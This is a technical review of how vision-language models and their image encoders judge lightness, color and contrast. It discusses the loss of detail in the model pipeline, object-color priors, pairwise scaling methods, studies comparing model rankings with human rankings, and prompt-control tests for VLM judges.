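A single word such as "lightness" doesn't specify what the model should judge. Blakeslee and McCourt point out that the CIE definition assumes similar lighting, so it doesn't cover a comparison between a spot in shadow and one outside it. If the criterion is whether a label stands out, the relevant quantity is the ratio of the label's luminance to that of its immediate background, and the prompt should name both the label and the background.

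Watanabe's results suggest that a current model's answers depend more on whether it is asked what "is" or what "looks" true than on whether the illusion is explained to it. To test whether a particular judge follows this distinction, one can ask it both questions about pairs for which the answers differ, such as equal grays on black and white backgrounds. The test also needs pairs of different grays on unequal backgrounds, because otherwise a judge that has learned to say "same" whenever it recognizes an illusion will pass.

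## Where fine visual detail is lost inside a model

A VLM judge can miss a difference between two images because the difference is lost before it reaches the language model, or because it reaches it but doesn't affect the answer. Two small edits to a photograph of a gray wall serve as examples. One raises the whole wall from 128 to 130 in every channel. The other adds one-pixel-wide stripes that alternate between 128 and 130.

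The model's software reads the image file and resizes the picture. A patch embedding then turns each small square of pixels into a vector, an image encoder processes the vectors in many layers, and a connector converts them into the form the language model accepts. Later steps cannot restore detail that an earlier step removed.

### The file and its color profile

Both edits change pixel values by two steps, so they survive in an 8-bit file. Rounding can erase fainter edits, so Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025, *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics*) made the image encoders they tested accept fractional pixel values. JPEG files also lose detail because they usually store color at half the resolution of brightness, which blurs together fine stripes that differ only in hue.

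A file can also carry a color profile, which defines the colors that its numbers stand for. Many phones save photographs in Display P3, which covers more vivid colors than sRGB. The P3 value (200, 100, 100) is the same red as (215, 93, 97) in sRGB. Software that treats the P3 numbers as sRGB passes on a duller red, about 3 ΔE00 from the right one. If both images in a comparison have the same profile, their colors shift in a similar way and most of the difference between them survives. But if a judge compares a P3 original with an sRGB export of the same photograph, the model receives different numbers for two images that look identical on a good screen. Converting both files to sRGB beforehand avoids this.

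### Resizing and tiling

Most models limit image size, and their software shrinks larger images. Halving the width and height replaces each block of four pixels with roughly their average. The brighter wall stays at 130, but the stripes average to a uniform 129.

Shrinking an image can change its lightness as well as its contrast. Most resizing software averages the stored pixel values, so a fine checkerboard of black and white pixels becomes a gray with a value of 127.5, which gives off about 21% as much light as white and has an L* of about 54. A person who stands far enough away for the squares to merge receives 50% as much light as from white, which corresponds to a pixel value of 188 and an L* of about 76. Gravel, foliage and printed text contain milder versions of this pattern, so shrinking can make them darker than they should be.

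Some models cut a large picture into tiles and encode each tile separately, often along with a small copy of the whole picture. If two areas to be compared fall in different tiles, the encoder never processes them together at full resolution, so the language model has to compare them.

### Patches

A typical patch is 16 pixels square and has three channels, so it contains 768 numbers. Raising the wall's RGB values by two steps changes every number by 0.8% of its range, and the patch vector changes in proportion. Small differences in a flat color are therefore easily preserved in the patch vectors, and the distances between these vectors follow sRGB, as *Vision Language Models Inherit Human Color Perception* found using layer probes.

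Position inside the patch is harder to preserve. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grid2Matrix*, drew grids of colored cells on images 512 pixels square and trained a probe to read the cells back. A probe is a small model that learns to predict a property from the internal vectors of a larger model, which stays unchanged. These probes used the image encoder's output, before the connector. With three colors, guessing gets 33% of the cells right:

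| Grid | Cells per patch | Qwen3-VL-8B encoder | InternVL3.5-8B encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 48 × 48 | 2.25 | 72% | 99% |
| 64 × 64 | 4 | 55% | 69% |

The probes recovered cells well inside a patch more accurately than cells split by a patch boundary, so shifting a picture by a few pixels could change which details survive. A larger encoder didn't always help. Qwen3-VL's smaller encoder, with 300 million parameters, kept 82% of the cells in the 48 × 48 grid, ten percentage points more than the 400-million-parameter one in the table. The cells had bold colors such as red, white and blue, so the test measures how well an encoder preserves the positions of colors, not how well it preserves small color differences.

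### Contrast in the image encoder

Cai and colleagues tested small contrast differences directly, in 45 encoders and related models. They gave each encoder a pair of images, such as a flat gray field and the same field with a faint grating, and measured the angle between the two output vectors:

S = (1/π) arccos(F₁·F₂ / (|F₁| |F₂|))

F₁ and F₂ are the vectors, and S is 0 when they point in the same direction. Cai and colleagues computed S directly from the encoder's vectors, without using a probe or asking a question. If an encoder resembled human vision, every pattern at the human threshold would produce about the same S, and S would rise as the contrast rose above the threshold. They therefore took contrasts between half and twice the human threshold and correlated S with the distance from the threshold. For the matching test, they measured the error against human settings.

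Six of the nine tests measured detection, two measured masking and one measured matching. Masking occurs when one pattern makes another on top of it harder to see, which is why compression marks are less visible in grass than in sky. The matching test measures when two clearly visible patterns seem to have equal contrast. People judge the contrast of easily visible patterns about equally well whether the patterns are fine or coarse, although their thresholds for detecting faint patterns differ greatly between the two.

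| Human trait | Encoders that share it |
|---|---|
| Highest sensitivity to medium detail | DINOv2 and the Stable Diffusion encoder, roughly; OpenCLIP and SAM-2 respond irregularly |
| Lower sensitivity in dim areas | The main models tested, but their sensitivity falls faster |
| Higher sensitivity to larger patterns | Most, though only DINOv2 does so at about the human rate |
| Masking | DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, closely |
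| Equal apparent contrast for fine and coarse patterns | DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, roughly |

None of the encoders followed the human contrast sensitivity function closely. Cai and colleagues suggest that training photographs contain many patterns on top of other patterns but very few faint patterns on blank backgrounds. If so, an encoder may be better at comparing two textured photographs than at finding faint stripes on a wall. Variants of a single model family scored very differently, with no clear relation to their size, so a good result for one version of OpenCLIP is weak evidence that another will do well.

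Some encoders produced an S of 0 for most patterns near the human threshold, but this doesn't prove that they lost the patterns. The cosine of a very small angle is so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic can't represent angles below about 0.02 degrees. Rounding could therefore hide a small change in an encoder's vector that a trained reader might detect.

### The 50-encoder color study

In *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, Engy Ehab and colleagues asked whether the colors that people can't tell apart from a reference color are also the ones whose vectors are closest to the reference's vector. They tested about 50 encoders on 18 reference colors, at four levels of chroma and a fixed lightness. For each reference, they used ΔE00 to predict the ellipse of colors that people can't distinguish from it. They then sampled 250 colors inside the ellipse and 250 outside it, all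 within a circle whose radius was twice the ellipse's longest radius.

Each encoder processed every color as a flat patch. The 250 colors with the highest cosine similarity to the reference formed the encoder's region, which was compared with the human region using mean intersection over union (mIoU). This score divides the number of colors in both regions by the number in either, so a perfect match scores 1. The best encoder scored about 0.22, and the paper concludes that human-like color thresholds don't emerge from current training methods.

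That score is below chance. If k of the encoder's 250 picks lie inside the ellipse, the two regions together contain 500 − k colors, so the overlap is k / (500 − k). Random picking puts 125 inside and scores 125/375, or one third. Some other cases, worked out for an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, show how odd 0.22 is:

| How the 250 colors are picked | Picks inside the ellipse | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
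| By ΔE00 | 250 | 1.00 |
| By straight-line distance in CIELAB | about 231 | 0.86 |
| By distance along the ellipse's long axis only | about 171 | 0.52 |
| At random | about 125 | 0.33 |
| By the best encoder | about 90 | 0.22 |

Even an encoder that ignored one of the two color directions would beat chance, because half of the sampled colors fall in the small ellipse around the reference. To score 0.22, an encoder would have to place distant colors closer to the reference than nearby ones. It is hard to see why some 50 encoders would all do that.

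The more likely explanation is that the calculation differs from its description. According to the paper, small ellipses make high scores easier to reach, but ellipse size shouldn't matter if the circle grows with the ellipse and half of the colors always come from inside the ellipse. If the 500 colors were instead spread evenly over the circle, an ellipse twice as long as it is wide would contain only an eighth of them, and picking that many at random would score about 0.07. The best encoder would then be well above chance, though still far below human performance. A reversed sort, which would pick the least similar colors, could also produce scores below one third, and it would reverse the ranking of encoders.

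Until someone settles this, the score is weak evidence for a mismatch with human vision, and the paper's finding that self-supervised encoders (trained without labels or captions) did best is also weak. The similarity maps for individual colors are more informative because they show that encoders change faster in some color directions than in others, and that these directions partly agree with the human ellipses.

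*Beyond Color Geometry* (Igali and Shamoi, 2026) compares encoders with a different human reference, a model of color naming built from a survey of 2,496 people. The model can describe a color as, for example, partly red and partly dark red. Igali and Shamoi rendered 330 color chips as flat patches and as shaded spheres, then correlated the distances between an encoder's vectors with the distances between the human descriptions. For masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in missing parts of images, the correlation was about 0.67 on both kinds of image. For CLIP ViT-B/32, which learned by matching images with captions, it was 0.40 on patches and 0.56 on spheres. Some of the mismatch on flat patches may therefore arise because they look so unlike photographs.

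In the encoders trained on captions, agreement with the human reference was high at the input and fell steadily toward the output. On photographs, these encoders also preserved the main object's color better than the background's. Many VLMs use such encoders, so a VLM judge may be worse at noticing a color cast in the background than one on the main object.

### The connector

The connector often merges neighboring patches into one vector to save computation, but large color differences survive the merging. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that probes trained on the connector's output in Qwen, InternVL and Gemma models detected six basic colors with at least 99.6% accuracy on new images. This doesn't show whether a difference as small as that between pixel values of 128 and 130 survives.

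The color grids show how much can go wrong after the encoder. Qwen3-VL-8B had to write out each grid as a table of numbers, with one number per color. At 12 × 12 cells it got 35% of the cells right, about the level of guessing, although the probe on its encoder read every cell of a 32 × 32 grid. Gemini 3 Flash managed 99% at 12 × 12 and 88% at 20 × 20. GPT-5-mini scored 0% at 32 × 32, so far below guessing that its output was probably malformed.

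Lost color explains only part of this gap between the probe and the model. The probe was trained for the task and predicted all the cells at once, while the model had to write hundreds of numbers in order without losing its place. The accuracy of the two 8-billion-parameter models generally fell from left to right and from top to bottom, as it would if they were losing track of position. Comparing two patches requires much less tracking of position, so the grid results overstate the loss in a typical judging task.

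### The seen color and the usual color

A language model learns from text that bananas are yellow, which can interfere when the banana in the image is a different color. Researchers study this with recolored objects, and several of the experiments use *Visual-Counterfact*, a dataset from *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025).

In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) built a dataset by recoloring objects such as bananas and stop signs in ordinary photographs. They drew a box around each object and asked six open VLMs either "What color is the banana inside the box?" or "What color is the object inside the box?" The models reported the color in the image 64–79% of the time. Naming the object lowered the probability of that answer by 0.04–0.09. For objects with no usual color, such as cars and umbrellas, naming the object left the probability unchanged or raised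 it slightly, so the drop comes from the color the name implies.

When the researchers drained the color from the photographs in steps, the influence of the name grew in five of the six models. Naming the object lowered accuracy by a relative 6–12% at full color and 10–36% when about 15% of the saturation was left. The recolored objects differ greatly from their usual colors, whereas a judge of subtle edits may have to decide whether a banana has a slight green cast. If expectations matter more when the visible evidence is weak, they could affect that judgment more than a judgment of whether a banana is purple.

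Leaving out an object's name doesn't remove the expectation about its color, because the model can still recognize the object. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, trained probes to predict the usual color of 708 kinds of object from encoder vectors. With color photographs, the probe on the base version of DINOv2 was right 77% of the time. With grayscale photographs whose brightness was also evened out, it was right 44% of the time, compared with 14% for always choosing the most common color. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, so the association between bananas and yellow can come from the image encoder as well as the language model.

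Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, looked for where in a model an object's usual color overrides the visible one. They gave ten VLMs 493 recolored images and compared the models' internal vectors for each image with those for its normal version. In most models, the vectors differed by about as much when the model gave the usual color as when it gave the visible one. Probes could also read the visible color from early layers about equally well in both cases. The researchers conclude that the models register the visible color but sometimes fail to act on it. They also report that the gap between the two color words' final-layer scores predicts the answer, but this is almost true by definition, since the model chooses its answer from those scores.

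Larger models were more faithful to the image. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL2 favored the visible color on 58% of images, and the 26-billion-parameter version did so on 87%. For Qwen2-VL, the share rose from 75% with 7 billion parameters to 96% with 72 billion.

Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, tested the opposite error. They showed five VLMs a blue strawberry, for example, and asked what color strawberries usually are. The models gave the usual color only 18–56% of the time and otherwise mostly reported what was in the image. The researchers then switched off a small set of attention heads (2.5–4.8% of the total), the components that move information between positions. After that, 68–96% of the answers that had given the usual color changed to the visible one, but only 0.8–7.5% of the answers about the visible color changed. These models therefore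 seem to report the image by default and give the usual color only when particular heads supply it. All five models have 10 billion parameters or fewer, and the analysis covers only images on which the model correctly answered questions about both the usual and the visible color.

A probe's success doesn't guarantee that the model can use what the probe finds. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) studied three VLMs that answered yes/no questions about which objects were in a picture. In 68–91% of the errors, the middle layers contained the correct answer. Zhang replaced the activity of whole layers to test whether this information drives the answers, and they didn't meaningfully change. The part of the model that produced the answers was not using the information. In the recolored-object studies, "encoded" may sometimes mean only that information is present, not that the model uses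 it.

### How weak encoder scores and human-like answers can coexist

The 50-encoder study found little agreement with human thresholds, yet ΔE00 was the best predictor of Gemini 3 Flash's and Qwen3-VL's answers in the 68,000-trial study. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) gives some support to the second result. Models judged which of two color differences was larger, and their answers were scored against ΔE00. Over 24 items, accuracy was 92% for GPT-5.4, 88% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 75–79% for four Qwen models. On the four items where distance in linear RGB gives a different answer from ΔE00, no model consistently gave the RGB answer, but four items are too few to show that the models follow ΔE00 instead.

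The studies conflict less if the 0.22 was miscalculated. They also tested different models. Ehab and colleagues' list of encoders doesn't include SigLIP 2, which Qwen3-VL's encoder is based on, and Gemini's encoder isn't public. Training an encoder as part of a VLM can also change it. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva found that in some models object and color information became harder to read from the encoder but reappeared after the connector or inside the language model.

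How the vectors are read matters too. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so it treats (10, 1) and (20, 2) as identical, even though the first number alone distinguishes them. It also can't give extra weight to the few directions that carry color. A language model learns which directions are useful, and Qwen3-VL's language model receives vectors from several encoder layers, not just the last. Ehab and colleagues acknowledge that cosine distance may miss information that later processing can extract.

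"Aligned with human vision" means something different in each study. Ehab and colleagues compared the shapes of small regions around single colors. The 68,000-trial study tested which of several formulas best predicts when a model detects a difference, whatever the size of the model's threshold. Igali and Shamoi compared encoders with the way people name colors. Another study, which Ehab and colleagues cite, compared 16 networks with human similarity ratings of 93 colors, and only CLIP models matched the fine structure of the ratings. But on Igali and Shamoi's measure, the CLIP models did much worse than the masked autoencoders.

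A direct test would compare the encoder and the full model of the same VLM. Researchers could train a probe on the encoder's output to tell a reference color from its neighbors, then ask the full model about the same pairs. If the probe needed a ΔE00 of 1 to tell two colors apart and the full model needed 4, the later steps would be losing or ignoring differences that the encoder keeps. If both needed 4, smaller differences would already be missing from the encoder's output or hard to read there, and a better prompt would be unlikely to recover them.

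## Ranking whole photographs by contrast, colorfulness and color realism

A threshold is the smallest difference people can see, but many of the images people give to VLM judges differ plainly. If two photo filters both raise contrast noticeably, even a thorough set of thresholds can't show which one raises it more. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, mapped eight people's thresholds across a whole plane of color space, with about 6,000 trials per person, but the map gives only the smallest visible step at each point. Adding up these steps can overestimate how different two colors look, because of the diminishing returns that Stark and colleagues studied. Color categories, such as green and blue, also affect large differences more than small ones, according to *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies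 category effects*.

### From choices to a scale

Psychologists instead build a scale from people's choices between images. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, assumed that the varying impressions of an image's contrast follow a normal curve, and that an observer picks whichever image seems to have more contrast at that moment. The more the two curves overlap, the more often the observer's choice changes, so the choice rate reveals the distance between them:

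S₁ − S₂ = z √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

S₁ and S₂ are the images' positions on the scale, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the spreads of their curves. z comes from the choice rate for image 1, by the same conversion as in the formula for d′. The correlation r is positive if the two impressions tend to rise and fall together. In the simplest version, Case V, all the spreads are equal and r is zero, so the square root is the same for every pair and the distance between the two images is proportional to z.

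Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, give an example with three images and 30 choices per pair. Suppose the images are a soft, a medium and a strong rendering of one photograph, and 30 people choose the one with more contrast:

| Pair | Choices | Rate | z | Distance, if a 75% rate is one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium over soft | 27 of 30 | 90% | 1.28 | 1.90 |
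| Strong over medium | 23 of 30 | 77% | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Strong over soft | 30 of 30 | 100% | infinite | infinite |

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk print 2.72 for the top pair, which would fit 29 choices out of 30, not 27.

The other two pairs explain the unanimous one. By their distances, strong should sit 1.28 + 0.73 = 2.01 above soft, which predicts a choice rate of 97.8%. At that rate, a group of 30 people would choose strong unanimously about half the time. Maximum likelihood estimation uses all three pairs together, finding the positions that make the 90 choices most probable. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk add a mild assumption that very large distances are unlikely. In their simulations, distances came out too large without that assumption and too small when they discarded the unanimous pairs.

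They call their unit a just-objectionable difference, not a JND, because a blurred copy and a noisy copy of a photograph can be equally far from perfect. The two copies then share a point on the quality scale, though anyone can tell them apart. What a scale measures therefore depends on the question used to produce it.

Thurstone considered Case V suitable only for "rather coarse scaling", because images can have different spreads. His companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, has an example in which B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B just as often. Each specimen's spread is 1.5 times the previous one's, so B and C are 1.5 times as far apart as A and B. An oddly rendered photograph that looks punchy to some people and murky to others could have a wide spread.

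The method also assumes that small differences add up to large ones, so it can't reveal diminishing returns. *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments* (Teti, Turton and colleagues, 2022) replaces that assumption with a curve estimated from the data. Observers decide which of two test stimuli differs more from a standard. The simulated experiment used 320 such triplets with 25 to 300 answers each, or 8,000 to 96,000 answers in total, which is a lot for people to give but not for a VLM.

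The distances are harder to interpret when a VLM judge rarely changes its answers, because nearly all the disagreement then comes from pooling scenes. If such a judge finds slightly more contrast in tone-mapping operator A's version than in operator B's in all ten scenes of a test, A wins every comparison and the distance between them is infinite. If A has far more contrast in eight scenes and slightly less in two, it wins 80% of the time and the distance is only 0.84. The scale then reflects how reliably one operator beats another across scenes, not how large the difference in contrast is, so the order of the operators is easier to trust than the distances between them.

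### Six models and seven renderings

Mehmood and colleagues used Thurstone's method to score the seven tone-mapping operators on contrast, colorfulness and overall preference. Each of the 20 observers judged 273 pairs, enough for the 210 pairs in the set plus 63 repeats. That makes 5,460 judgments in total, but the researchers report 2,730, so it is unclear how many answers each human score is based on. The six VLMs ran at their default setting, which allows answers to vary between the three repeats. The researchers replaced the image names with letters so that no model could recognize an operator by its name.

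They then compared each model's ranking of the operators with the human ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. In the table, the percentage after each correlation is the average share of the model's answers that changed between runs:

| Model | Contrast | Colorfulness | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.54 (1.9%) | 0.93 (1.0%) | 0.54–0.64 (1.3%) |
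| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.79 (2.5%) | 0.11 (6.0%) | 0.54–0.64 (10.5%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.75 (4.4%) | 0.77 (8.9%) | 0.86 (7.6%) |
| Grok-4.1 | 0.54 (6.7%) | 0.43 (7.3%) | 0.54–0.64 (8.3%) |
| InternVL-3.5-38B | 0.14 (17.8%) | 0.89 (14.9%) | 0.54–0.64 (13.0%) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.86 (2.5%) | 0.93 (2.9%) | 0.54–0.64 (6.4%) |

No model does well on everything, and the data can't support a ranking of the models because each correlation compares two orderings of only seven operators. Qwen's lead over Gemini on contrast, 0.86 against 0.79, could come from two neighbors swapping places in one ranking. With seven points, a measured correlation of 0.54 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.9, and one of 0.86 with a true value from about 0.3 to nearly 1. By the same rough calculation, which treats the correlations as independent, only two of the 45 possible comparisons between models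 are significant at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. Both concern colorfulness, where Gemini trails Claude and Qwen.

The models can be compared with each other on all 210 pairs, and they do differ. Claude and Grok have the same contrast correlation, 0.54, but they chose different images on 46% of pairs. Gemini and InternVL disagreed about colorfulness on 51% of pairs, about the rate expected if both had chosen at random. It is still unclear which models' choices are closer to people's.

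Repeatability is a poor guide to how well a model's rankings match people's. InternVL changed 15% of its colorfulness answers between runs and still ranked the operators almost as people did. Gemini changed only 6%, but its ranking was nearly unrelated to theirs. Random changes mostly cancel out over ten scenes and three runs, but repeating the question doesn't remove a stable error. Mehmood and colleagues don't mention swapping the images within a pair, so a preference for A or B could also look like a stable judgment of contrast.

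The models' written reasons, even when plausible, are also weak evidence that their verdicts match what people see. For contrast, the models typically cited the separation between highlights and shadows, deep blacks and a lack of haze. For colorfulness, they cited saturated, vivid hues. These criteria are sensible, but models that cited them often chose opposite images.

To find out what drives overall preference, the researchers predicted each observer group's overall scores from its contrast and colorfulness scores. People gave more weight to colorfulness than to contrast, as did Qwen, Gemini and InternVL. GPT-5.2 gave more weight to contrast but had the highest correlation with human preference. A model can therefore rank photographs much as people do while weighting the two qualities differently, and it might then fail on images that score high on one and low on the other.

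Some models matched people better when the renderings differed more. For each scene, Mehmood and colleagues measured how widely the seven human scores were spread. In scenes with a wide spread, GPT-5.2 and Gemini agreed more with people on contrast, and Gemini also agreed more on colorfulness. Claude, GPT-5.2 and Qwen matched people well on colorfulness at every spread. Part of the improvement may be unrelated to the models' vision. When human scores are close together, small amounts of noise in the human data can change their order, and even a perfect judge would then correlate poorly with them.

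### Realistic or merely vivid

People weight colorfulness heavily, so the image they prefer may not be the one with the truest color. In *Too Vivid to Be Real?*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that most image generators, when asked for realistic pictures, produced images with more saturation and contrast than real photographs. They attribute this partly to automatic scorers trained on human preferences, because developers tune generators to earn high scores.

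One test varied the saturation of real photographs, and the scorers consistently gave higher marks to unnaturally vivid versions. This is the clearest evidence of a bias toward saturation because nothing else in the photographs changed.

For a larger test, they took 189,490 photographs, had a VLM write a caption for each, and had image generators produce six new pictures from every caption. The six differed in guidance scale, a setting that controls how strongly a generator follows its caption. At each step the generator makes one prediction with the caption and one without, and combines them:

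prediction = without + s × (with − without)

A higher scale s usually makes colors more saturated and contrast harsher. Fang and colleagues raised s from 7.5 to 30, ranking the real photograph as most realistic and the generated images as less realistic with each increase. They used most of these ranked sequences to train their own scorer, the Color Fidelity Metric (CFM).

The scorers then had to pick the more realistic image in two sets of 5,000 pairs. One set paired generated images with neighboring guidance scales, and the other paired a photograph with a generated image. Separately, three trained people rated each of 6,690 generated images:

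| Scorer | Two generated images | Photograph and generated image | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 44.3% | 42.7% | 0.63 |
| MPS | 44.4% | 46.2% | 0.67 |
| PickScore | 51.4% | 48.5% | 0.71 |
| HPSv3 | 57.5% | 58.3% | 0.74 |
| CFM | 83.6% | 80.1% | 0.85 |

The results on pairs of generated images don't show that the scorers strongly favor vivid color. A scorer that always chose the more saturated image would score close to 0%, but the existing scorers score close to 50%. High guidance can also visibly damage an image, which may lower its score enough to offset the reward for saturation. Four older scorers, which measure general image quality, did far worse on the photographs, choosing the generated image in 76–79% of pairs. Color may not be the reason, because generated images are often smoother and cleaner than photographs.

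CFM's large lead in the pair tests is partly due to its training on the same kind of guidance sequence. Its lead on the human ratings is smaller but more informative. The raters considered sharpness and lighting as well as color, which may explain why scorers with near-random results in the pair tests still correlate with the ratings at 0.63 or more. The guidance scales started at an ordinary setting and only went up, so the sequences contain no deliberately faded pictures, and a scorer could do well on them by preferring muted color. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance covers only a limited range of color errors.

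CFM and HPSv3 are both built on Qwen2-VL, an open VLM, so the gap between them probably comes more from what they were trained to reward than from Qwen2-VL's visual ability. Without the captions, CFM's correlation with human judgments fell from 0.85 to 0.79. Realistic color depends on the subject, and a green that suits a lawn would look wrong on a face.

All of these are trained scorers. Fang and colleagues didn't ask an ordinary VLM judge which of two pictures had the more realistic color, so such a judge's bias could be larger, smaller or absent. Anyone who wants to measure realism should at least avoid asking which image is "better", since people may also choose the more vivid one.

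### Lightness from similarity ratings

Researchers can also build a scale without naming any attribute. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, showed VLMs 360 photographs of rocks in pairs and asked them to rate how similar each pair looked from 1 to 9, collecting 64,620 ratings per model. They then used multidimensional scaling to place the images in a space where similar ones lie close together. They chose eight dimensions to match an existing space made from human ratings, and rotated each model's space to align with it.

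Lightness was the dimension on which the VLMs matched people best, although the question never mentioned it. The table gives the correlation between model and human positions on the three dimensions that concern light and color. The last two rows are image-only networks, for which the researchers used distances between internal vectors instead of ratings:

| Model | Lightness | Strength of color | Red–green hue |
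|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| CLIP image encoder | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

Rotating one space to fit another always produces some agreement, but with eight dimensions and 360 images, chance would give a correlation of only about 0.15. The lightness result is therefore solid. However, the rocks range from pale to nearly black, so the result doesn't show that the models can order two rocks of almost equal lightness.

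The weak hue results may partly reflect the limit of eight dimensions. When Sanders and colleagues used ten dimensions for GPT-4o, its hue correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The model's ratings contained hue information, but lightness, grain, shininess and other properties accounted for more of the similarity. A judge that gives one overall similarity score may also give little weight to even a hue shift that it detects.

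The method also removes differences in how models use the rating scale. GPT-4o gave lower ratings than people, and a prompt encouraging it to use the middle of the scale changed the spread of its ratings. The resulting map barely changed, because the scaling uses only the order of the ratings.

Sanders and colleagues then predicted how people sort 120 of the rocks into ten geological types. The map from GPT-4o's ratings accounted for 89% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 84% for the map from human ratings. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so the human map contained more noise. A model that rates every pair in the same way can give a better estimate of typical human perception than a small sample of people, provided the model has no systematic error.

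### Overall quality and small defects

Mahdizadeh Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *ImagenWorld*, compared a VLM judge with people on a broader mix of images, including photographs, artworks, charts and screenshots from 14 generators. Three people rated each image on four criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated it on the same ones. The researchers correlated each person's ratings with the average of the other two people's, then did the same for the model. Bias is the model's average rating minus the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1:

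| Criterion | Person with other people | Model with people | Model's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 | −0.07 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.55 | 0.62 | −0.01 |
| Makes sense as a picture | 0.50 | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Free of visual flaws | 0.64 | 0.59 | +0.06 |
| Overall | 0.68 | 0.72 | −0.02 |

The model matched the group better than a typical person did on everything except visual flaws, such as garbled text, warped edges and extra limbs. It was also too lenient about these flaws, by about a quarter of a point on the original five-point scale. Halos and faint color casts are also easy to miss, so a judge might be too lenient about them as well, but *ImagenWorld* has no separate criterion for color or contrast. The study used only one judge, and newer models may be stricter.

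Agreement was again lower when the images differed less. On images generated from text alone, the model's overall ratings correlated with people's at 0.79 for SDXL, an older generator of uneven quality, but at 0.39 for GPT-Image-1, whose images people rated almost uniformly high. People also agreed less with each other on the GPT-Image-1 images. A judge that performs well on a mix of good and bad images can therefore do much worse at choosing between two good ones.

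A VLM judge with a high overall score can still reward different things than people do. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers and several VLMs to compare pairs of generated images on overall quality and on six attributes, including aesthetics, style and anatomy. People's overall verdicts were strongly related to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall verdicts were closely tied to the presence of those objects, and GPT-4o's ratings of the attributes were almost unrelated to one another.

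The difference may not be entirely a weakness of the models, because one person rated all the attributes of a pair, and a good general impression tends to raise every rating. A judge that rates contrast separately from its overall preference for a picture would be useful, whereas the judges that Vu and colleagues tested lost little accuracy when the question named no criterion. But GPT-4o's ratings of single attributes correlated with people's at only 0.34 to 0.50, so the apparent independence of these ratings could also be noise. Having only one rater per pair limits how high any model's correlation could be.

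## How question wording and answer format change the verdict

A judge's agreement with people is always measured with a particular question wording and answer format. In the study by Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, wording changed the measured contrast sensitivity, and Claude's answers to Watanabe depended on whether the question asked what "is" or what "looks" lighter. Wording has little effect on other answers. In the Watanabe illusion, a slanted line points at the top dot of a column, but people see it as pointing at a dot near the middle. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026) reports that five VLMs make errors in the same direction. Their typical answer stayed the same when the prompt named the illusion or added any of 390 introductions to the question, and changed only when the prompt disclosed the correct answer. Changing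 one part of the prompt at a time while keeping the images the same shows how much the prompt matters.

### The VisionQ controls

Vu and colleagues built *VisionQ*, a set of 309 questions, from computer vision papers. For each question, annotators found the sentence in a paper that named the best result in a figure and the criterion on which it won. That result became the correct answer. The researchers then cut the competing results out of the figure, shuffled them and combined them into one picture, each labeled with a letter. The judge saw this picture and a question naming the criterion, but not the paper's caption or claim. The best judge scored 68.6%.

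Only 39 of the questions concern image appearance, which includes contrast, color and exposure. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69% on them, but they come from just 16 papers, and its true score could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 87%.

Six judges, from the small open model Gemma-4-E4B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, also answered altered versions of the questions. Each alteration has a counterpart for a judge of contrast:

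| What changed | Effect on the six judges | Test for "Which image has more contrast?" |
|---|---|---|
| Order: each image appears once in every position | Same image chosen in every order on 20–65% of questions (14% for guessing) | Swap the two images and ask again |
| Criterion: "Which output is better overall?" | Judges kept 86–97% of their accuracy | Ask which image is better, and which is more colorful |
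| Images: white tiles, or pictures from another question | Accuracy of 27–33%, about the level of guessing | Send two blank squares |
| Reference: the original image added above the options | Up 5–10 points for the five larger judges, down 9 for the smallest | Show the unedited photograph above the two edits |

The blank-image test shows whether a judge can answer correctly without seeing the images. If a judge shown only blank squares still picks the correct answer much more than half the time, the correct answer probably sits in one position too often, or the text contains a hint. Vu and colleagues also mirrored every image, and the accuracy of the three judges they tested barely changed, so the judges were probably not recalling the published figures.

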